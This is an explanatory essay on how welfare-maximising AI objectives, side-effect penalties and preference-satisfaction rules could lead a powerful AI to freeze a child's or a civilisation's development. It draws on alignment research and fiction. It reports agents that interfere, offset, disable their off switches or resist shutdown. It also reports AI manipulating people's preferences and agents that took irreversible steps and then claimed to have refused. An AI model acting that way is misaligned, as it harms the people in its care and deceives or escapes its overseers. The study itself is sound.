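# Why an AI that optimises human welfare might stop people from developing, for example by keeping children from growing up

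## What is the worry, and where does it come from?

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what people actually intend. In one thought experiment from the field, a very powerful system whose only goal is to look after human welfare is caring for a baby. It can let the baby grow up, or it can keep the baby as it is, fed, safe and content, for as long as the system lasts. Parents don't face this choice because they can't stop a baby from growing. A system that could would have to choose, and it would have only its goal to guide it. The worry is that many goals that sound kind would lead it to make the wrong choice and keep the baby from growing up.

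The example of a baby that an AI might keep from growing up comes from Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He raised it in 2023, in an online dispute with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, about whether an AI that had taken power would care at all about the people under it. Soares argued that even if the AI cared a little, and used a tiny share of its resources to satisfy people's preferences, "satisfying preferences" could mean several things. The AI might grant wishes exactly as people spoke them, in which case only the most careful people would come out alive and well. It might go by the preferences that people's choices reveal, by what they say they want, or by wishes they have never thought through. Or it might go by extrapolated volition, which means what people would want if they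 knew more, thought better and had matured further. In brackets, Soares also asked whether an AI that set out to satisfy a baby's preferences would "have the baby age".

He did not answer, and the phrase "satisfy its preferences" does not settle the question, because it could fairly mean either the baby's current wishes or those of the adult it would become. A baby wants milk, warmth and a familiar face, and has no wishes about adulthood. If the AI counts only the baby's current wishes, growing up does nothing to satisfy them and creates many new ones, some of which will go unfulfilled. If the AI counts the adult's wishes, it has already assumed that the baby should become that adult, which is what it was supposed to decide.

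Soares gave a second, similar example, in which humans come across a young alien species. The humans could give the aliens what they want, leave them alone to mature, or teach them the meaning of friendship. Each option could pass for kindness, but the aliens would turn out very differently depending on which one the humans chose. Soares guessed that humans would teach them.

### Objectives, optimisers and gaps

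An objective is a rule that gives every outcome a score. For example, a ministry that ranks schools by exam passes gives them an objective in which more passes mean a higher score, whatever else happens in the classrooms. A welfare objective scores outcomes by how well people are doing, using some stated measure such as reported happiness or the number of wishes fulfilled.

An optimiser is a system that searches for the action that scores highest on its objective. A phone's route planner, for example, compares routes across town and returns the quickest.

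A specification failure occurs when a result meets the objective as written but isn't what the people who set it wanted. Suppose a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish in an hour, and they soon learn to hang up on anyone with a difficult problem. They finish more calls without breaking any rules, but customers with difficult problems are worse off than before.

Welfare objectives have the same problem. Arbital's *Happiness maximizer*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of alignment ideas, describes an early proposal to train an AI to recognise pictures of smiling faces and treat them as its reward, in the hope that a more advanced version would value happiness. But smiles are easy to produce without making anyone happy. The entry also describes how defenders of such proposals typically respond to objections. They replace smiles with pleasure, then happiness, then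 "true happiness", and finally tell the AI to do what we mean. Each change makes it harder to claim that the goal is as simple as "just make people happy".

This problem matters little while the optimiser is weak. A babysitter told to keep a child happy until six o'clock has perhaps a dozen options, such as reading a story, offering a biscuit or walking to the swings. None of them interferes with the child's growth, so it doesn't matter that the instructions never mentioned growth. The babysitter also shares the parents' unspoken ideas about what raising a child is for, and would reject a monstrous option without having to think about it.

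This changes once both of those protections are gone. Let *A* be the set of actions open to the system and *U* its objective, so that the system picks the action in *A* with the highest *U*. Suppose *U* leaves out something people value, *g*. Two actions that differ only in *g* then score the same, and an action that gives up all of *g* for a slightly higher score beats one that keeps it. Whether such an action exists depends on how large *A* is, and greater capability enlarges *A*. Adding actions can never lower the best available score, but it can lead the system to choose one that reduces *g* to zero.

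In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine that engineers somehow give a superintelligence nearly all human values and omit only the preference for novelty. It would steer towards a future in which the same "best" day repeated forever. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a person's days average 7 out of 10 and the best day of the year reaches 9. A phone app with this objective might recommend a better restaurant and raise the average to 7.1, and the missing preference would do no damage. A system that could stage any day would choose 365 copies of the best one, worth 3,285 points, over 365 varied days, worth 2,555. It would still choose the copies if the varied days improved, unless every one became as good as the best. Boredom would not necessarily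 change the choice, because a system able to edit memories could remove any tedium that lowered the score and keep the repetition.

The app and the superintelligence in this example have the same objective but differ in what they can do, so good behaviour from a limited system is weak evidence about a powerful one. If Anyone Builds It makes this point against anyone who sees an AI act nicely 95 per cent of the time and concludes that it is 95 per cent nice. The AI's nice behaviour has many possible reasons, and some of them no longer apply once it can reshape the world. People will then flourish only if the outcome that the system ranks highest, among those it can reach, includes flourishing people. This argument is based on reasoning about how maximisation works, without experimental evidence, and it doesn't show how likely anyone is to build a system that maximises so single-mindedly. It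 still seems sound as a warning against reading too much into a good record.

### Four goals that could keep a child a child

At least four welfare goals could lead a powerful optimiser to stop a child from growing up, each for a different reason.

- Keeping people as they are, or state preservation, makes growing up a departure from the state the system is there to maintain.
- A system that satisfies people's wishes has an easier task with a child, whose wishes are few and cheap, than with the adult who would come to want other things.
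- Making people happy favours more childhood whenever the chosen measure rates a child's days above an adult's.
- Guarding people from harm counts against adulthood because an independent life holds dangers that a well-guarded nursery does not.

These four problems are worth distinguishing because fixing one can leave the others in place. An AI with no attachment to the present state of the world might still keep children from growing up if it found that a six-year-old is the easiest person to satisfy. An AI that ignored people's wishes might do the same because of the accidents that happen in adult life.

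An AI's goal of preserving humanity can also be mixed with other goals. If Anyone Builds It compares such an AI with people who want to preserve nature. Given the technology, those people would probably remove some of nature's horrors, such as larvae that eat their way through living flesh. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change some things about them too, and might keep a version of humanity that it preferred.

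The same problem could affect a whole civilisation. Suppose an AI picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want". It might govern by the values of the 2020s, when its training began in earnest, even if humanity grew wiser over tens of thousands of years and found those values badly constraining. It might fulfil every preference people appear to have, including spite and vengeance, when people left to themselves would have outgrown some of these preferences or learned to handle them. Or it might let humanity change but steer the change in a direction of its own. The first two would stop a civilisation from developing, much as the other system stops a child from growing up. The third is a different failure, because people do develop but the AI chooses what they become.

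### What the claim assumes

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the AI has the power to stop human development, whether by altering bodies and brains or by controlling everything a person encounters, and that nobody else can overrule it. Without that power, an AI whose goal favours permanent childhood would have smaller effects, perhaps by reassuring people too much or habitually doing the difficult parts of tasks for them.

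The other assumption is that the goal gives growth no weight of its own. Growth might well still count indirectly, because children who grow up become nurses and engineers who raise other people's welfare. But an AI powerful enough to halt development could probably do the nursing and engineering itself, so this indirect reason for letting people grow up fades at about the point where the AI becomes able to prevent it. If the goal does give growth its own weight, whether the AI would halt development depends on how large that weight is relative to everything else in the goal.

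Even under both assumptions, the AI would keep a child from growing up only if remaining a child scored higher than growing up. That depends on how welfare is measured, so each possible goal has to be examined separately.

Nobody in this discussion offers the frozen child as a forecast. Soares and Yudkowsky write of their own list of futures gone wrong, "They aren't predictions." They do not find the repeated day plausible either, because engineers who could load every value except novelty could almost surely stop the AI from acting before they had finished. They expect instead that the AI will not care about people in any useful sense and that no people will be left. The frozen child is a way to examine a goal that sounds harmless, by supposing that the AI fully achieves it and looking at what is missing.

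### The older story

A version of this worry appeared in fiction long before it appeared in the alignment literature. Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" was published in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, under a warning that to protect mankind was to destroy it. Its protagonist, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in a small town. A rival shop opens overnight, run by slim black robots called humanoids. Each wears a plate with the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". One politely tells Underhill that it is time to discuss liquidating his business, and that the humanoids have been "successful in eliminating human unhappiness" on many other planets.

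The humanoids keep their promise. They take over policing and bank counters, free of charge, and then everything else, and they forbid any activity in which a person might get hurt. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing *The Humanoids*, the novel that grew out of the story, describes a ban on "anything dangerous, exciting, or new". The humanoids perform brain surgery on people who resist, which leaves them content. Their inventor, Sledge, built them after his discoveries had led to a war that destroyed his planet. He made them impossible for humans to exploit so that nobody could use them for war, but this also means that he cannot correct them. When he tries to shut them down, he fails and they operate on him too. He wakes with no memory of his former life and says that he is happy. Underhill rides home with his hands folded, because there is nothing left for him to do.

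The humanoids are working as designed. By 1947 readers of the magazine already knew Isaac Asimov's benevolent robots, whose Three Laws had appeared in full five years earlier. According to the Libertarian Futurist Society's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, Williamson was looking at those same robots from another angle. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, which compares the two codes, finds the same basic rules in both. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction", to let one come to harm, and it ranks above obedience to human orders. A robot under such a law has to prevent every risk it can foresee and prevent, so the people in its care lose a little more freedom each time its abilities improve.

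The humanoids in the story take away people's chance to attempt things and get better at them, which is a large part of growing up, though they don't halt anyone's bodily growth. In Larry McCaffery's *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991), Williamson traced the story's emotional force to his infancy. He spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of Sonora, in a house with curtains for doors. His mother was afraid of kidnappers, mountain lions and the scorpions that crawled over the mud floor. His father built a crib, and she kept him in it too long, when he needed to get out and crawl. He told McCaffery that he understood her good intentions and that the scorpions were real, but the experience still left him with "a deep seated distrust of benevolent protection".

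## How can a goal of keeping things as they are block growing up?

An AI whose goal is to keep people as they are could hold a child back even when there is no danger, because it could count growth itself as damage. Williamson's mother, by contrast, kept him in his crib because there really were scorpions on the floor. Whether the AI would count growth as damage depends on what its designers took "preserving a person" to mean.

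Preserving something can mean keeping it exactly as it is or keeping it alive as it changes. A curator preserves a painting in the first sense, while a gardener who preserves an apple tree waters it and expects it to be taller next year. Either sense could apply to an eight-year-old girl. If she is a particular arrangement of body and mind, with this height, these milk teeth and this fear of dogs, then growing up gradually destroys her, and not much of her is left by eighteen. But if she is a continuing life, she is still the same girl at eighteen, and keeping her at eight harms her.

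Parents can cherish a child as she is and still want her to grow up. An objective, however, has to give her a score at eighteen, and the score depends on whether the objective rewards keeping her the same or letting her develop. Whoever writes the objective therefore chooses between the two, perhaps without noticing. A formula that compares the present world with a snapshot from the start treats the girl as a fixed state, so it counts her growing up as a deviation.

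### Penalties on side effects

Researchers have written formulas of this type for a sensible reason. In reinforcement learning, designers train an AI agent by rewarding it for doing a task, and they tend to forget everything that isn't the task. A robot with a reward for crossing a room quickly will walk straight through a vase. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but there is no end to the list of things a robot shouldn't break. A general penalty on changing the world would save them from writing the list. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the usual form, which in words is:

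total reward = task reward − λ × (distance between the world as it is and a baseline)

The baseline is the state of the world against which the system measures its effects, and λ sets how much weight a unit of distance from that state gets relative to the task. Lindner and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Rohin Shah, explain that this might work because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes roughly covers what the designers left out. The argument is good for furniture but poor for an eight-year-old, because nobody thinks of her present state as finished.

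Designers have mostly considered three baselines.

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein used a version of it in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), where the comparison is with a world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on.
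- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done everything it did up to its last step, and then nothing.

The choice among them can decide whether a child grows up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI watches over the girl from her eighth birthday to her eighteenth. Each year of growth takes her one unit further from how she was at eight, the AI receives the penalty at the end of each year, and λ is 1. The AI could block her growth with a single intervention at the start, which would lower its score by 20 points.

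Under the starting-state baseline, letting the girl grow adds a penalty of 1 point after the first year, 2 after the second and so on up to 10, for a total of 55. Blocking her growth adds 20 points and nothing after that, because she stays as she was at the start, so the AI blocks it. Under the inaction baseline, the AI compares her with the girl she would have become if the AI had done nothing, who is also growing. Letting her grow now adds no penalty. Blocking adds the same 20 points plus another 55 as she falls further behind, for a total of 75.

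| Baseline | Letting her grow | Blocking her growth | Choice at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 55 | 20 | Blocks |
| Inaction | 0 | 75 | Lets her grow |
| Stepwise inaction, without looking ahead | 0 | 21 | Lets her grow |

The stepwise figure is low because the AI is penalised only once. At the end of the first year, the girl is one unit behind where she would have been. After that, she would stay blocked even if the AI did nothing, so the baseline is now a girl who is already blocked. If the drug took a year to act, the AI would avoid even that one-point penalty. If the AI also looks ahead and adds up the whole difference between the two futures, the total returns to 75. The size of the penalty matters when another part of the objective favours childhood. A gain of 30 points from keeping her small would outweigh a penalty of 21 but not one of 75.

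Under the starting-state baseline, the AI blocks the girl's growth when 55λ is greater than 20, or when λ is above about 0.36. This threshold depends on how far ahead the AI plans. With λ at 1, the penalty adds up to 15 points over five years and 21 over six, so the AI starts blocking her growth once it plans six years ahead. Over seventy years, if people kept changing at the same pace, it would block growth at any λ above about 0.008.

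Lowering λ until she can grow does little to solve the problem, because a λ too small to make the AI stop a change of this size is also too small to keep the AI from causing one if it would gain 20 points by doing so. Lindner and colleagues note that, in general, the useful range of λ may be narrow and hard to find safely, since the agent cannot do its job if λ is too high and the penalty doesn't protect anything if λ is too low.

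Designers could instead try leaving growth out of the distance measure. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, that every action rearranges a vast number of atoms, so a useful measure has to pick out the changes that people care about. This is hard to do for a child, because her knowledge, character and friendships are what people most want an AI to leave alone, but also what changes most as she grows. If the measure includes her beliefs, every school year counts as damage, but if it leaves them out, the AI can rewrite them without penalty.

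### An agent that takes away someone's sushi

The best-known test of these baselines comes from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. It uses a gridworld, a toy environment made of squares that a simple program, called the agent, crosses one step at a time. After each move the agent makes, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right. If the dish reaches the end of the belt, a customer eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there in the same number of moves whether it avoids the sushi or steps onto the belt and knocks the dish off.

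The agent's task has nothing to do with the sushi. But once a customer eats the sushi, it is gone for good, so the meal is an irreversible change that the agent did not cause. An interference incentive is a reason, created by the agent's objective, to prevent such a change.

The researchers paired each baseline with three ways of measuring distance. Unreachability is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Relative reachability averages how much harder each state of the toy world is to reach than it would be from the baseline. Attainable utility, which comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues, averages across a set of goals how much the agent's best possible score has changed. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with random exploration only in the first 9,000. The researchers scored its behaviour from 0 for interfering to 1 for the best possible performance.

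Without any penalty the agent scored 0.8, since it had nothing to gain from the dish and usually left it alone. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 because the agents took the sushi off the belt. Every penalty that used the inaction or stepwise inaction baseline scored close to 1. The researchers tried eight values of λ between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the best one, so poor tuning doesn't explain the zeros. Interfering took these agents no extra moves, so even a small penalty made it worthwhile. The girl's case has a threshold only because the agent has to give something up to block her growth.

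The agent penalised for unreachability left the customer's sushi alone even with the starting-state baseline, but only by accident. The belt moves whatever the agent does, so the starting state becomes unreachable almost immediately and the penalty stays at its maximum. The agent can't lower the penalty, so it has no reason to interfere. A child living through one more day would have the same effect. The measure is useless as protection for the same reason, because breaking a hundred vases is penalised no more than breaking one. The researchers introduced relative reachability to correct that fault, but it is one of the two measures that led the agent to take the sushi.

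These worlds are very small, and the researchers call them simplistic, so we can learn little from them about how an advanced AI would behave. They do show that even a program that can barely find its way across a grid will interfere if its formula rewards interference, without being hostile or having any theory of what is good for people.

### The incentive, defined exactly

Two years later Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, put the idea into mathematics. They start from a baseline policy, π′, a rule for what the agent does by default, such as nothing. Then they set the task reward to zero, so that the agent collects only the part of the reward meant to prevent side effects. Let W be the total of that part, with later amounts counting for less, that a policy collects from the initial state *s₀*. An interference incentive exists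 if some policy π does better than the default:

W_π(*s₀*) > W_π′(*s₀*)

In other words, an agent with no job to do still has a reason to step in.

The side-effect term in this paper is a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable, rather than a penalty on distance. The authors illustrate the trouble with a world of just two states, *x₀* and *x₁*. By default the world moves from *x₀* to *x₁* and can never go back, but the agent can also choose to stay in *x₀*. A future task may require *x₀*, with probability F(0), or *x₁*, with probability F(1). Let γ, a number just below 1, be the factor by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay. Leaving out what the two policies have in common, following the default earns γF(1) and staying put earns γ(F(0) + γF(1)). Staying put therefore wins whenever

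F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1)

Now let *x₀* be a child and *x₁* an adult. If γ is 0.99 and the two kinds of task are equally likely, growing up earns a reward of 0.495 and remaining a child earns about 0.985, because a child can still grow up later but growing up can't be reversed. Growing up would earn more only if tasks that need an adult were more than a hundred times as likely as tasks that need a child. A reward for keeping options open therefore favours remaining a child, and continues to do so for as long as she uses none of those options.

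Krakovna and colleagues fix this by counting a future task only to the extent that it would have been achievable by default. They prove that the fix removes the incentive to interfere in any deterministic world, meaning one without chance. They also reran the sushi restaurant experiment with a longer route for the agent that interferes. The agent still took the dish once per episode without the fix, but never took it with the fix. When a small neural network estimated the rewards, the agent took the dish 0.64 times per episode without the fix and 0.05 times with it.

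Chance makes the repair harder to apply. For example, a person who walks into a room might knock over a vase one time in ten. The agent should let the accident happen when it would have happened anyway, and should not break the vase the other times. To do that, it has to compare the world with what would have happened on that particular occasion, and it is unclear how anyone could arrange this outside a simulation. Children are at least as unpredictable. An AI that compared a real girl with the average of its forecasts would have some reason to pull her back towards the average whenever she turned out unusual.

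### A child who would die without treatment

Under the inaction baseline, the agent lets the girl grow because she would have grown anyway. By the same reasoning, it lets her die of an illness that would have killed her anyway. Krakovna and colleagues accept this in their 2020 paper. They write that the default can have bad outcomes, but the agent doesn't cause them, so they aren't side effects of its actions.

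Suppose the girl falls ill at eight and will die within the year unless the AI treats her. Suppose also that the distance between a living girl and a dead one is 10 units a year, again an invented figure. Under the inaction baseline, the AI loses 100 points over ten years if it saves her, because the world differs from the one without the AI in every year she is alive. If the task reward for a cure is 60 points, the AI lets her die. The starting-state baseline does better at first. Her death would also change how things were and lose the AI 100 points, so the AI treats her. Then it blocks her growth, because 20 is still less than 55.

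A reward of 120 for the cure would lead an AI with the inaction baseline to treat her. But if the AI receives the whole reward on the day of the cure, it could then let the illness return after a year, which would reduce its penalty from 100 points to 10. This is called offsetting, and a harmless version of it appeared in the 2018 experiments. An agent earned 50 points for lifting a vase off a belt that would otherwise have carried it to its destruction. With five of the eight penalties that used the inaction baseline, the agent lifted the vase off, collected the points and put the vase back on the belt.

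The stepwise baseline removes this incentive. Once the AI has cured the girl, the living girl is the default, and undoing the cure would itself incur a penalty. But people want some offsetting. If the AI sedates her for an operation, it ought to wake her afterwards. A stepwise penalty that looks ahead penalises the AI for her long sleep at the moment of sedation. From then on sleep is the default, so waking her does nothing to reduce the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point with an agent that leaves a front door open on its way to the shops, so that the wind knocks over a vase inside. In their 2020 paper they therefore return to the inaction baseline and rely on the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting, for instance by rewarding the AI for every year in which the girl is well. Lindner and colleagues, who regard offsetting as an unsolved problem, object that an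 agent that keeps receiving such rewards has a reason to resist being switched off.

Another way to keep the penalty for the rescue low is to penalise only losses. Relative reachability in its basic form does this. Saving the girl closes off almost nothing that her death would have left open, so the rescue incurs almost no penalty. But in the 2018 experiments, the penalties that counted only losses from the inaction baseline also led agents to disable their off switch, while those that counted change in both directions did not. A penalty on losses alone would also fail to protect the girl's growth once the AI has cured her, because being alive but stuck at eight does not count as a loss compared with being dead.

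This last problem also affects the original thought experiment, where the AI is the baby's carer and the baby starves if the AI does nothing. Lindner and colleagues make the general point with a car on a highway, where doing nothing means a crash. In the 2018 paper's example, an agent is driving on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would wreck the car, so the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee on the seats. Similarly, an AI running a nursery would not be penalised for stunting a child's growth.

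The obvious remedy is to compare the AI with a competent carer rather than an absent one. Experts can sometimes write down what such a carer would do, though Lindner and colleagues warn that this takes time and isn't always possible. The description would also include the fact that children grow up, so the designers would have settled for themselves whether the AI should allow it. That may well be the right thing to do, but a general penalty was attractive because they wouldn't have to.

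### Where the research went

Few researchers now defend the starting-state baseline. Naiff and Goel drop it after one paragraph, saying "this level of stagnation does not seem desirable in the real world". *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also rejects it, because it might penalise changes the agent didn't cause, and uses the stepwise baseline instead.

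A similar problem can still return through a simplifying assumption. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) designs an assistant with five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. The impact term builds on attainable utility. The formula assumes that inaction leaves the world exactly as it is, which is reasonable in a short game about an off switch, but a child grows even when the assistant does nothing. The paper doesn't discuss natural change. Taken literally, though, the formula would add a child's growth during a step to the penalty, and because low impact ranks above the task, the effect would resemble a very large λ. The top goal, deference, protects the child in this design because the assistant has to wait for a person's approval before it acts,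 and the person can refuse.

Work on agents built from language models mostly does not use baselines. *RLVP* (2026), a method for training agents, penalises particular acts under the rule "penalize *commission*, never omission". The agent is therefore not penalised when a child grows, or when a child goes untreated. The paper also found that agents trained on the penalty alone, with no reward for the task, finished none of their tasks, because doing nothing useful was the easiest way to avoid a penalty. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly addressed unrequested changes by language-model agents in testing rather than in training. Those tests tend to find agents acting when they shouldn't, rather than freezing. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, found that some agents took an irreversible step and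 then claimed to have refused.

Specialists have known for years about the problem with telling an AI to keep the world in its starting state, so an explicit instruction of that kind is unlikely to be what stops a child from growing up. The risk is greater when designers don't realise they are choosing a baseline, for example when they ask a system to "protect" a population and measure its success by comparing people with a record of how they used to be.

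### People as relics, people as wildlife

An AI might also come to value preservation without anyone specifying that goal. Some people hope that a superintelligence might therefore keep humans for their historical interest. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think an AI is very unlikely to care about its history in this way. If it did, they say, it might keep people's brains in amber, or a digital file recording how their atoms used to be arranged. If the goal is only to keep things as they are, such a file is better than a living girl, because she would change as she grew up.

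*Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives a different answer to the hope that an AI would look after humans as conservationists look after nature. The earlier example of parasites showed that people would probably edit what they preserve, and this piece adds that they are also selective about what they preserve. They campaign for pandas while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out with little notice, and many would gladly lose the mosquitoes that carry malaria. An AI with its own tastes might find some human states of mind abhorrent and breed people without loneliness, or without music.

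This argument answers the hopeful analogy well, but it is weaker as a prediction because it uses humans as a guide to a mind that the authors expect to be quite unlike a human one. It also suggests a different outcome from children never growing up. The warden of a nature reserve lets the cubs grow up, since otherwise the species would soon die out. An AI that conserved humanity in this way would need at least some children to become adults, unless it could make new people by other means. It could let every child grow up and still make sure that no generation turned out differently from the one before.

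## How can a goal of satisfying people's wishes stop those wishes from changing?

An AI whose goal is to give people what they want could keep a child from growing up, even if it has no preference for keeping the world the same. It can satisfy a wish by changing the world to fit it, as a waiter does by bringing the soup that someone ordered. It can also influence the wish itself, so that the person comes to want whatever is easiest to provide, or never stops wanting it. A waiter can do very little of this, but a powerful AI might find it easier than changing the world. A child's wishes are already easy to satisfy, so the AI would only have to stop them from changing.

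An AI told to satisfy someone's preferences could still stop them from changing, because the instruction doesn't specify whether earlier or later preferences count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and help her order fast food. The assistant can't satisfy both her earlier and her later preferences. In a second version, the assistant has learned in training that Alice ends up more satisfied if it soothes her worries about her health than if it keeps encouraging her to eat well. It therefore soothes her, and she keeps eating badly, content with an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

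A child is an extreme case because almost everything she wants will change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews the psychological research on how preferences shift with age. Adolescents become more sensitive to rewards and to their peers, so novelty and social approval matter more to them. Later in life, people care more about emotional stability and close relationships. A girl of six will want different things at sixteen and at sixty, so an AI told to satisfy "her" preferences needs a rule for choosing among them. Some rules lead to preference lock-in, where the AI keeps her wishes fixed because it scores better on its objective if they don't change.

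### A model in which the person changes

Researchers usually describe an AI agent's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It lists the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that gives every step a number. The reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their dynamic reward MDP, or DR-MDP, keeps track of the person as well as the world. The person has a cognitive state, θ, which covers everything in her mind that affects how she rates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. What happens next follows the rule

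T(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

which gives the probability that the world will be in state *s′* and the person in state θ′, given their present states and the AI's action *a*. An action can therefore change what someone wants just as it can move a cup. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and two of these functions can give the same event different numbers.

Suppose an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone, and Bob rates each step. In his natural state, he gives 10 for being left alone and −100 for being shown a conspiracy theory. One exposure turns him into a believer, who gives 100 for further exposure and −100 for being left alone, which returns him to his natural state. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30 points, while showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points. An AI that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at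 each moment will therefore convert him, although he would have hated the idea beforehand.

Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, because no plan is best by both sets of ratings. Most people would probably side with the natural Bob. Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers in a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once exercise has energised her, she rates nudges at 100, even for times when she would be tired again. Here many readers may side with the later Diana. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so a formula that uses only the states, ratings and probabilities cannot recommend nudging Diana without also recommending that the AI influence Bob.

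The same is true of children, because a good education and indoctrination can both receive low ratings from the child beforehand and high ratings from the same person afterwards. Real data can be just as ambiguous. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of people whose moral preferences shifted over time, some participants considered fewer features of each case in later sessions. An AI should perhaps go by their earlier choices if they had stopped weighing everything in front of them, but their later choices are the better guide if they had reached a settled view.

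### Ten years with one child

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI looks after a girl for ten years. It can meet 95 per cent of a child's wishes, which are mostly for things like pancakes, stories and company, but only 60 per cent of an adult's, which might include a particular job or the love of a particular person. After the first year, the AI either lets her mature, which for simplicity happens all at once, or keeps her a child for the other nine years. Each year gets a score between 0 and 1.

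If the AI judges each year by the wishes she holds that year, holding her back scores 10 × 0.95, or 9.5. Letting her grow scores 0.95 for the first year and 0.6 for each of the other nine, for a total of 6.35, so the AI holds her back.

The trouble seems to be that the AI can shape the wishes that will later determine its score. Its designers might therefore score all ten years by the wishes she had at the start. But a small child would not think much of adult life, which offers little of what she enjoys. Say that a year of it scores 0.2 by her initial wishes. Letting her grow up would then earn 0.95 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.75, while holding her back would still earn 9.5, so the change strengthens the case for holding her back.

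A third possibility is to score each year by the wishes she would have had without the AI, which are a child's in the first year and an adult's after that. By an adult's wishes, a year of prolonged childhood scores only 0.1, so holding her back scores 0.95 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.85, in total. Letting her grow still scores 6.35, so this time the AI lets her grow.

| Wishes that set the score | Holding her back | Letting her grow | The AI's choice |
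|---|---|---|---|
| Those she holds at the time | 9.5 | 6.35 | Holds her back |
| Those she held at the start | 9.5 | 2.75 | Holds her back |
| Those she would have had without the AI | 1.85 | 6.35 | Lets her grow |

An AI can hold a child back whether its goal is to satisfy the wishes she has today or to follow her wishes as they change. In the first case, her adult wishes never count. In the second, they count only if she comes to have them, and the AI decides whether she does.

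Making the AI more capable of satisfying adults would help only under the flexible objective, and only if it became at least as good at satisfying adults as it is at satisfying children. If it could meet 94 per cent of an adult's wishes, it would score 9.41 for letting the child grow up and would still hold her back. Some of the gap would probably remain however capable the AI became, because two adults can want the same job or want each other to change.

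Deducting points for the intervention wouldn't help much either. Under the flexible objective, every year of holding her back gains 0.35 points, so the AI would make up a one-time deduction of 2 points in the sixth such year. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar general result for a simple DR-MDP with two reward functions and a one-way switch between them. If the AI adds up ratings as the person gives them, and the ratings after the switch average higher in the long run, then an AI that plans far enough ahead will always make the switch. The AI in their theorem causes a change rather than preventing one, but in both cases it loses points once and gains points every year.

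An AI that planned only a short way ahead would have less reason to stop a child from developing, but it could make other mistakes. It might do her homework every evening because she would rather play. Similarly, a short-sighted recommender system might promote clickbait, which pleases users at first but later leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations. Only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid clickbait, and this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer planning horizons.

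### Eight rules for whose wishes count

The three ways of scoring the girl's decade are among eight notions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compare. They call them real-time reward, initial reward and natural shifts reward.

| Notion | Whose wishes count | Main weakness | In the girl's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she holds at each moment | Manipulation | Holds her back |
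| Final reward | Those she holds at the end | Manipulation | Holds her back |
| Initial reward | Those she held at the start | Lock-in | Holds her back |
| Myopic reward | Those she holds now, for the next step only | Manipulation that pays off at once | No reason either way |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers choose | Everything depends on the choice | Depends on the set |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | No help in improving on them | Lets her grow |
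| Constrained real-time reward | Those she holds, if the AI leaves their development alone | Doing too little | Lets her grow |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have, each with a veto | Doing too little | Lets her grow |

Final reward relies on hindsight, on the grounds that people's judgement generally improves with time. But it gives the AI even more freedom to manipulate people than real-time reward does, because their earlier objections don't count. The AI would convert Bob even if it had only one step to plan for. In the girl's case, the AI can keep her a contented child, who rates the decade at 9.5 when it ends. If it let her grow up, the adult would give the nine grown-up years a total of 5.4 points and the first year at most 1, so the AI could never earn more than 6.4.

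Initial reward is the notion most prone to lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, the AI keeps him one, and converts him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot that has learned what he wants and then trained to provide it. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot may go on encouraging them even if he would later have questioned them. Asking people again from time to time what they want may not solve this, because a girl whom the AI has held back for five years would still want what she wanted five years ago.

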